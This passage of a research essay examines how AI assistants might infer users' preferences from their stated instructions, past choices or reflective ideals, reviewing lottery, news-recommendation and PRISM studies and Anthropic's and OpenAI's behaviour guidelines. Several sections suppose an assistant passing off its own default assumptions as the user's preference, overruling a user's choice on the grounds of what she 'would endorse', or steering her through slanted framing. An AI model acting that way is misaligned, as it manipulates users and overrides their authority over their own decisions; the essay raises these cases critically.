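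Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%. An easy choice reveals little about a person because most people would make the same one, much as most people would say that saving is a good idea.

### Why the instructions fell short

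People's instructions averaged 239 characters, about two or three sentences. Claude's averaged 1,546 and referred far more often to expected value, the average payout of a lottery. The agent predicted almost as well from Claude's text as from the choices, so the information in the choices can be put into words. Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap largely reflects people's difficulty describing their preferences.

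That conclusion is plausible, though the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Claude's text was a summary of people's choices, so it shows what a good summary can contain, but it doesn't show whether the people could have written one themselves. Accuracy also depended on who wrote the summaries. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, its own summaries led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's instructions, while Claude's summaries led to 74%. People whose instructions resembled Claude's had a smaller gap between their two agents, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

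Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Among people whose choices never departed from standard theory in the test questions, the two agents did about equally well. Each departure lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 for the agent given choices. People who rank lotteries by a simple rule can state it, but if they also give special weight to certainty, they have to notice that and find words for it.

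A present-biased person may face a similar problem, since they would have to describe two conflicting attitudes to the same delay. Ellis and Huang found that the agent given people's choices had a smaller advantage among those who described themselves as more patient. This is only a correlation, and they suggest that more patient people may be more able or willing to write good instructions. If the correlation also holds for decisions over time, short written instructions would be least informative about the people whose impatience a value learner most needs to understand.

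People also couldn't reliably tell which source described them better. The agent given their choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent given their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before seeing any results, everyone picked one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than guessing. A designer therefore can't solve the problem just by letting users decide whether an agent should follow their instructions or their choices.

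### When the words and choices disagree

For 25% of the new decisions, Claude predicted one option when given the person's instructions and the other when given their choices. When Ellis and Huang gave it both, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4's predictions conflicted for 28% of the decisions, and with both sources it followed the instructions in 49% of those cases.

Each decision had only two options, so when the two agents' predictions conflicted, exactly one was right. The agent with choices was 3 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about 14 of every 25 conflicts, and the agent with instructions in the other 11. Claude therefore leaned towards the agent with instructions, which was wrong about people's later choices slightly more often.

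Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because Anthropic's training method puts more weight on a user's stated goals than OpenAI's does, but they didn't test this explanation. The two widely used models had the same kinds of evidence about the same people and resolved conflicts in it differently. Neither the participants nor the researchers had told the models how much weight to give each source, so that normative assumption came from the models.

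### Why the experiment can't settle the question about patience

The lotteries involved risk but no delay, so choosing between them did not set a person's present preferences against their earlier or later ones. The instructions described how people wanted the agent to choose and included no regrets about their preferences or wishes to have different ones. The results show that people find it hard to put a preference into words, but they don't show how reliable people are when they say they dislike their own impatience.

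The experiment also judged agents by how well they predicted what people later chose, which makes choice the standard. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.8 gets ten offers of $100 or, a day later, $110. The $100 is available today in five of the offers and in a month in the other five. She writes, "Always wait for the larger sum," but takes the $100 only when it is available today. An agent that follows her instruction matches 5 of her 10 choices, while an agent that copies her past behaviour matches all 10. If her instruction were the standard, the same choices would score 10 for the first agent and 5 for the second.

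This matters less for lotteries, where there is little reason to think that people's later choices went against their considered view, but it determines the result for impatience. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias makes their choices differ from what they say, and they list such settings as a subject for future research.

### Broad priorities and specific requests

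Preferences are also hard to describe outside lotteries. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

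Answer length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and for which model wrote it. Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave more credit to answers whose text showed more of it, and found an average effect close to zero.

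Part of the trouble was measurement. Chen and colleagues had to estimate how informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalised words, for example, and this count barely matched what readers found informative. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favour the models that were strong on the qualities they had said they cared about. Stated priorities were therefore related to which models people favoured, but were a poor guide to which features of an answer a person would reward.

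Participants' specific requests were a better guide to how they weighed length than the priorities they gave in the survey. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for these requests, people's relative priorities among the surveyed qualities added no detectable information about length. The method for finding requests missed roughly four in five of them, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain.

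By analogy, an agent may learn less from "patience matters to me" than from "move $50 into savings every payday, and don't let me take it out before June". The second statement includes an amount and a date, and the person has had to consider what they would give up. But requests about the length of an answer are very different from decisions about money. PRISM also shares a limit with the lottery experiment, because it takes people's immediate ratings as the thing to explain, and someone can enjoy a long answer while thinking that they ought to read less.

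Knowing about the individual also helped very little with prediction. A general model ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time, and the most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, with no personal information, added 1.11 points. Participants had held a median of only six conversations, and a longer record might help more. But an agent with a new user will often have no more information than this, so its predictions will depend mostly on its general assumptions.

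### What fills the gaps

Those general assumptions include a default level of patience, which varies between models. *EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The yearly interest rates that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. If a user had said nothing about patience, an agent with the lowest rate would choose $108 in a year over $100 now, while an agent with the highest rate would take the $100. The paper warns that a model may fall back on its own tendencies where a user's instructions are incomplete.

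Most of these models were consistent within the task, and newer ones were generally more consistent. Adding the user's name made almost no difference, but changes in wording can matter much more. When Cedro and colleagues rewrote a question about waiting an hour as a request from the user, the payment at which GPT-4o would accept fell from €5.32 to €2.49. GPT-4o is now old, but in the more recent study of 193 countries, one rewording led Mistral Large 3 to value an hour at $25 in every country. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that prompts about the future led some reasoning models to choose later rewards, and that the models adapted only partly to who the user was or where they lived.

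Greater capability removes some of this instability. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. A small model picked the option that missed the deadline about half the time, while leading models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The deadline gave this question a right answer, but an agent can't determine through capability alone how much a particular user should care about next year.

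An agent could receive an ambiguous remark such as "I'm hopeless with money", interpret it using its own default assumptions, and present the result as the user's preference.

### Handing over decisions that involve time

People are poor at noticing such a substitution. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make choices about risk, time and other people's welfare, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the model's. Individuals also expected the model to choose roughly as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. A person may therefore hand over a decision in the mistaken belief that the agent is as patient or impatient as they are.

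That experiment measured what people expect of an agent, without giving the agent any evidence about them. The closest thing to a test of such evidence is a study of news recommendations that didn't use a language model. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they would actually like to read various articles, and how much they would ideally like to. They trained one program to predict the first answer and another to predict the second, using people's reactions to other articles. They then recommended articles to 6,488 new participants, who all read the articles they were given.

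For 2,504 of these people, the two programs recommended different articles. Apart from the first row, the results are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt that it made them better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
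| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Which program did better depends on the row. A company that counted clicks would fit its recommendations to people's actual preferences, while one that asked people afterwards would fit them to their ideals. The last row is some evidence that people meant what they said about their ideals, though it measures an intention rather than behavior, and the difference is small.

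The questions may also favour the ideals. People believe that an article with personal finance tips ought to make them better off, so participants may have said that it did without gaining anything from it. They answered straight after reading, so their views had no time to change as they did over years in the studies of work and pleasure. The new participants also never stated their own ideals, which the program inferred from patterns in what the first 898 had said, much as a language model uses other people's words to interpret one person's behaviour.

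### A direct test

A better experiment would combine Ellis and Huang's two agents with outcomes like those in the news study, and apply them to real decisions over time. It would work better with unpleasant tasks than with cash, which is a poor test of present bias. Suppose participants can transcribe 10 pages today or 12 pages next week. If every page is equally unpleasant, someone with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1 counts the later pages as 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 and puts the work off. Asked a week ahead, the same person discounts both options, compares 8 with 9.6, and plans to do the 10 pages on time.

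For the first month, participants would make both kinds of decision, some in advance and some on the day. They would also write down a general ideal, a specific instruction for an agent and, each week, anything they wished they had done differently. Researchers would ask participants how likely they were to finish the study, because someone who expects to drop out has a good reason to put work off.

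A language model would then draft four versions of each person's schedule for the second month, using their choices, their words, both or neither. The version with neither would show the model's default, and running the procedure on two models would show how much that default varies. Where the drafts differed, participants would see them without labels and pick one a week before the work, again on the day and a month later. One of the first two picks, drawn at random, would take effect, to give people a reason to answer carefully.

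Researchers could score each draft against all three picks, so neither advance plans nor choices on the day would set the standard alone. If people kept the schedule based on their words even with the pages in front of them, that would be strong evidence for trusting the words. If they preferred the schedule based on their choices at all three times, the words were probably borrowed advice or badly expressed. If they preferred the schedule based on their words a week before and a month after, but not on the day, the experiment would have found the same conflict as between saving $50 and saving $41, and someone would still have to decide which view should count.

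Another version should give the agent a different participant's words. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check by randomly reassigning stated priorities among people. If participants liked a schedule based on a stranger's statement as much as one based on their own, the agent would have been giving general advice about patience, and their own words would have added nothing.

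## Assistants told to serve what users endorse on reflection

Unlike researchers, companies whose assistants already manage budgets and book trips have to decide which of a person's views should count, because the assistant has to act on one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how they want their models to behave, and both documents address the gap between what users ask for now and what they might want after thinking it over. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

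### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. Anthropic published this version on 21 January 2026 and uses the document in training. According to the document, Claude should consider both what a user wants from the current exchange and the deeper goals behind that request. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.

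Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term, as media designed to hold attention can.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should support only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But if they said earlier that they want to improve their skills, simply supplying the code may not be in their interest.

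Under the guidance, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It should avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Askell and colleagues give no formula for balancing these considerations, since they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They say that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question. Two careful readers could agree that long-term flourishing deserves "appropriate weight" and still disagree about whether Claude should question a particular purchase.

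### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people, with the aim of maximising users' autonomy where safe and feasible. If two instructions from the same person conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, considering cues such as the time between messages.

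OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's five underlying values include faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it adds a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants.

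*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary focused on what looks new in the spec, quotes a passage about reflection. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, someone might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such points, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

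This wording is more definite than Anthropic's about who makes the final decision, though the two companies ask for much the same behaviour. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

### Do as I say, do as I do, do as I ought

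A designer could give an assistant any of three instructions. "Do as I say" means following the user's statements, and "do as I do" means following their past choices. "Do as I ought" is more ambiguous, since it could mean following what the user would endorse on reflection or what the designer or an expert believes is good for them. The published guidance refers mainly to what the user would endorse, but an assistant that misjudges this may substitute its designer's opinion.

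Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, draw a related distinction for attitudes to risk. An agent can be a proxy, which copies its user's attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits to get good outcomes. They imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each has about a 50% chance of a table at the new restaurant and is certain of one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance, while Kate prefers to be safe. A tool that maximised expected value would send both of them to the new restaurant, but a proxy would book Kate a table at the mediocre one.

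A proxy is harder to design for impatience than for caution. Nothing in the example suggests that Kate wishes she were bolder, so copying her caution serves her by her own standards. Someone with a β of 0.8 may dislike their impatience, and a proxy then has to follow either the preferences they had when they made a plan or the ones they have when they want to break it.

Lawyers and investment advisers face a version of this problem as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a procedure for building AI systems that meet such duties. The designer identifies whom the system serves and assesses their best interests, then makes the system loyal to those interests and careful in pursuing them. One justification for fiduciary duties is that no contract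 can cover everything, so the duties supply the standards the two sides would have agreed on if they could have negotiated every detail.

Expert standards sometimes fill the gap. Under the prudent investor rule, which many US states have adopted, trustees must manage money in line with modern portfolio theory. The theory helps them decide how to invest savings, but not how much a client should spend this summer. Economists have no agreed standard for how patient a person should be, as the dispute over the long-run criterion shows.

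### A savings plan in January and a holiday in June

Suppose a woman takes home $4,000 a month. In January, she asks her assistant to help her save 15% of it, and the assistant starts moving $600 into savings each month. By the end of June she has $3,600. She then asks the assistant to book an $1,800 holiday, which she can pay for only from those savings. If she books it and keeps saving $600 a month, she will finish the year with $5,400, or about 11% of her take-home pay. To get back to 15%, she would have to save $900 a month from July.

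An assistant told to do as she says has to decide whether her June request for a holiday replaces "help me save 15%." The June request is more recent, but the savings request was meant to last, and asking for a holiday doesn't clearly cancel it. She may want the trip and also expect the assistant to find a way to keep to the plan. If she had added in January, "Don't let me talk myself out of this," always following her latest instruction would defeat the purpose of that request.

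If the assistant goes by her past behavior, its answer depends on which records it uses. Six months of regular saving suggest she would skip the trip. If she has emptied her savings for a holiday in each of the past three summers, the longer record suggests she would go. The recent saving is also weak evidence about her, because the assistant made the transfers and she only had to leave them alone. Past choices may predict her next choice slightly better than her words do, as they did in the lottery experiment, but predicting that she will break the plan doesn't show that she would approve of breaking it.

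An assistant told to serve what a user endorses on reflection has to estimate what she would endorse after considering both the holiday and the savings. Whether she had that trade-off in mind when she made a statement matters more than when she made it. Her January statement seems reflective because it describes an intention about her future choices and names a figure, but she may have picked 15% from an article on New Year's Day and never thought about holidays. Her June request could be an impulse, or it could follow weeks of discussion with her sister. If she says, "I know this means missing my target, but it's our last summer before she moves abroad," she is making a considered judgment about her choices over time.

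One clue in the request is when the holiday starts. If she wants to fly tonight, present bias could explain why she is abandoning the plan. If the trip is in August, a β of 0.8 reduces the weight of the holiday and the later spending it would replace by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how she ranks them, just as it didn't for the $100 and $110 a month away. Unless making the booking is itself a pleasure, she would have ranked the two the same way in January, so something else has probably changed, or the January plan never took holidays into account.

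Her silence about the plan is harder to interpret. She may have forgotten it or decided to drop it. She may also assume that the assistant remembers the plan and would have mentioned any problem, in which case booking without comment would mislead her.

### When to remind, ask or guess

A reminder is useful when the assistant knows something she may have overlooked. The assistant could tell her that the trip would bring this year's saving down to about 11% unless she saved $900 a month from July. It can say this in one sentence, without having to work out what she really wants.

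A question is better when her answer would change what the assistant does next. After the reminder, it could ask whether she wants to lower the target, make up the difference or look for a cheaper trip. If she replies, "I know, book it," the assistant should book it. Raising the concern again would give her no new information and would start to pressure her.

Guessing makes sense when a mistake would cost little. Suppose she would pay $2 to avoid an interruption, and cancelling the holiday later would cost $600. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that her answer would stop the booking is above 1 in 300. For a $6 coffee, the chance would have to be above 1 in 3. An assistant that questioned every coffee because of the savings plan would annoy her more than it helped her. For the holiday, the assistant could also guess safely by holding a refundable ticket while it waited for her reply.

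Her January instruction was incomplete in the way Benthall and Shekman describe, since it left out holidays, emergencies and changes of mind. It may have been best for the assistant to ask her then what to do if she later wanted to spend the money. She might have answered, "Remind me once, then do what I say," or "Make me wait two days." In June, the assistant would then follow a rule she had chosen. That rule would still come from her view in January, so she should be able to change it, perhaps after the same two-day wait.

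### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that acts on what it thinks people would endorse could justify overruling almost anyone. If the woman says she wants the holiday, it can reply that she would think differently after reflection. If she reflects and still wants it, the assistant can conclude that she hasn't reflected enough. Nothing she says would count against its theory of what she would endorse, which may come from printed advice about thrift or from whatever its developers rewarded in training.

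Both companies' guidance rules out the most direct form of this, because the assistant may raise concerns but should leave decisions about the user's own life to the user. An assistant could still influence her in milder ways, such as describing the savings vividly and the holiday flatly, or offering three cheaper trips before the one she asked for.

Supporters of reflection can reply that following the latest request isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others. If the woman can book a holiday with one sentence but has to fill in a form to save more, the design favours spending. An assistant that always obeys the latest request also gives her complete control in June over a plan she asked it to protect in January.

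Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences helps shape those preferences, as questions about distant regret did in Keinan and Kivetz's experiments. An assistant that asked the woman how she would feel in ten years about missing the trip might push her towards the holiday, while one that opened with "You promised yourself 15%" might push her the other way. Stating the effect on her savings and then asking what she wants would probably push her less than either, but it would still draw attention to the plan.

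The reply shows that designers can't avoid influencing users, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. A reminder, unlike a refusal, leaves the woman free to book the trip. She also knows things the assistant doesn't, such as how tired she is and whether her sister will be free next year. The case for going further than a reminder is strongest if she asked for it in advance, as with the two-day wait.

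A company's commercial interests can give a user reason to distrust its assistant, whether the assistant does what she asks or urges restraint. A travel company's assistant might call a quick booking respect for her autonomy, and a bank's might call its warnings concern for her future. Benthall and Shekman list duties that other researchers have proposed for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest and being open about the objectives they pursue. These duties wouldn't determine how much she should save, but they would help her judge whose interests the advice served.

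### Finding out whether users regret the help

OpenAI's angry-email example illustrates a regret someone might have, but it isn't data about users. The news-recommendation study comes closer, but it didn't measure later regret, and its program chose articles without acting on readers' requests.

A developer could test the January and June case. When a user asks for a purchase that would break their savings plan, the assistant could decide at random whether to give a one-sentence reminder before proceeding. The developer could then compare how many users in each group went ahead, how many cancelled later, and how they felt about the decision after three months and after several years. It would need to survey people who gave up the purchase as well as those who made it. Surveying only buyers would overstate regret about spending, because it would leave out people who wished they had gone away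 with their sister.
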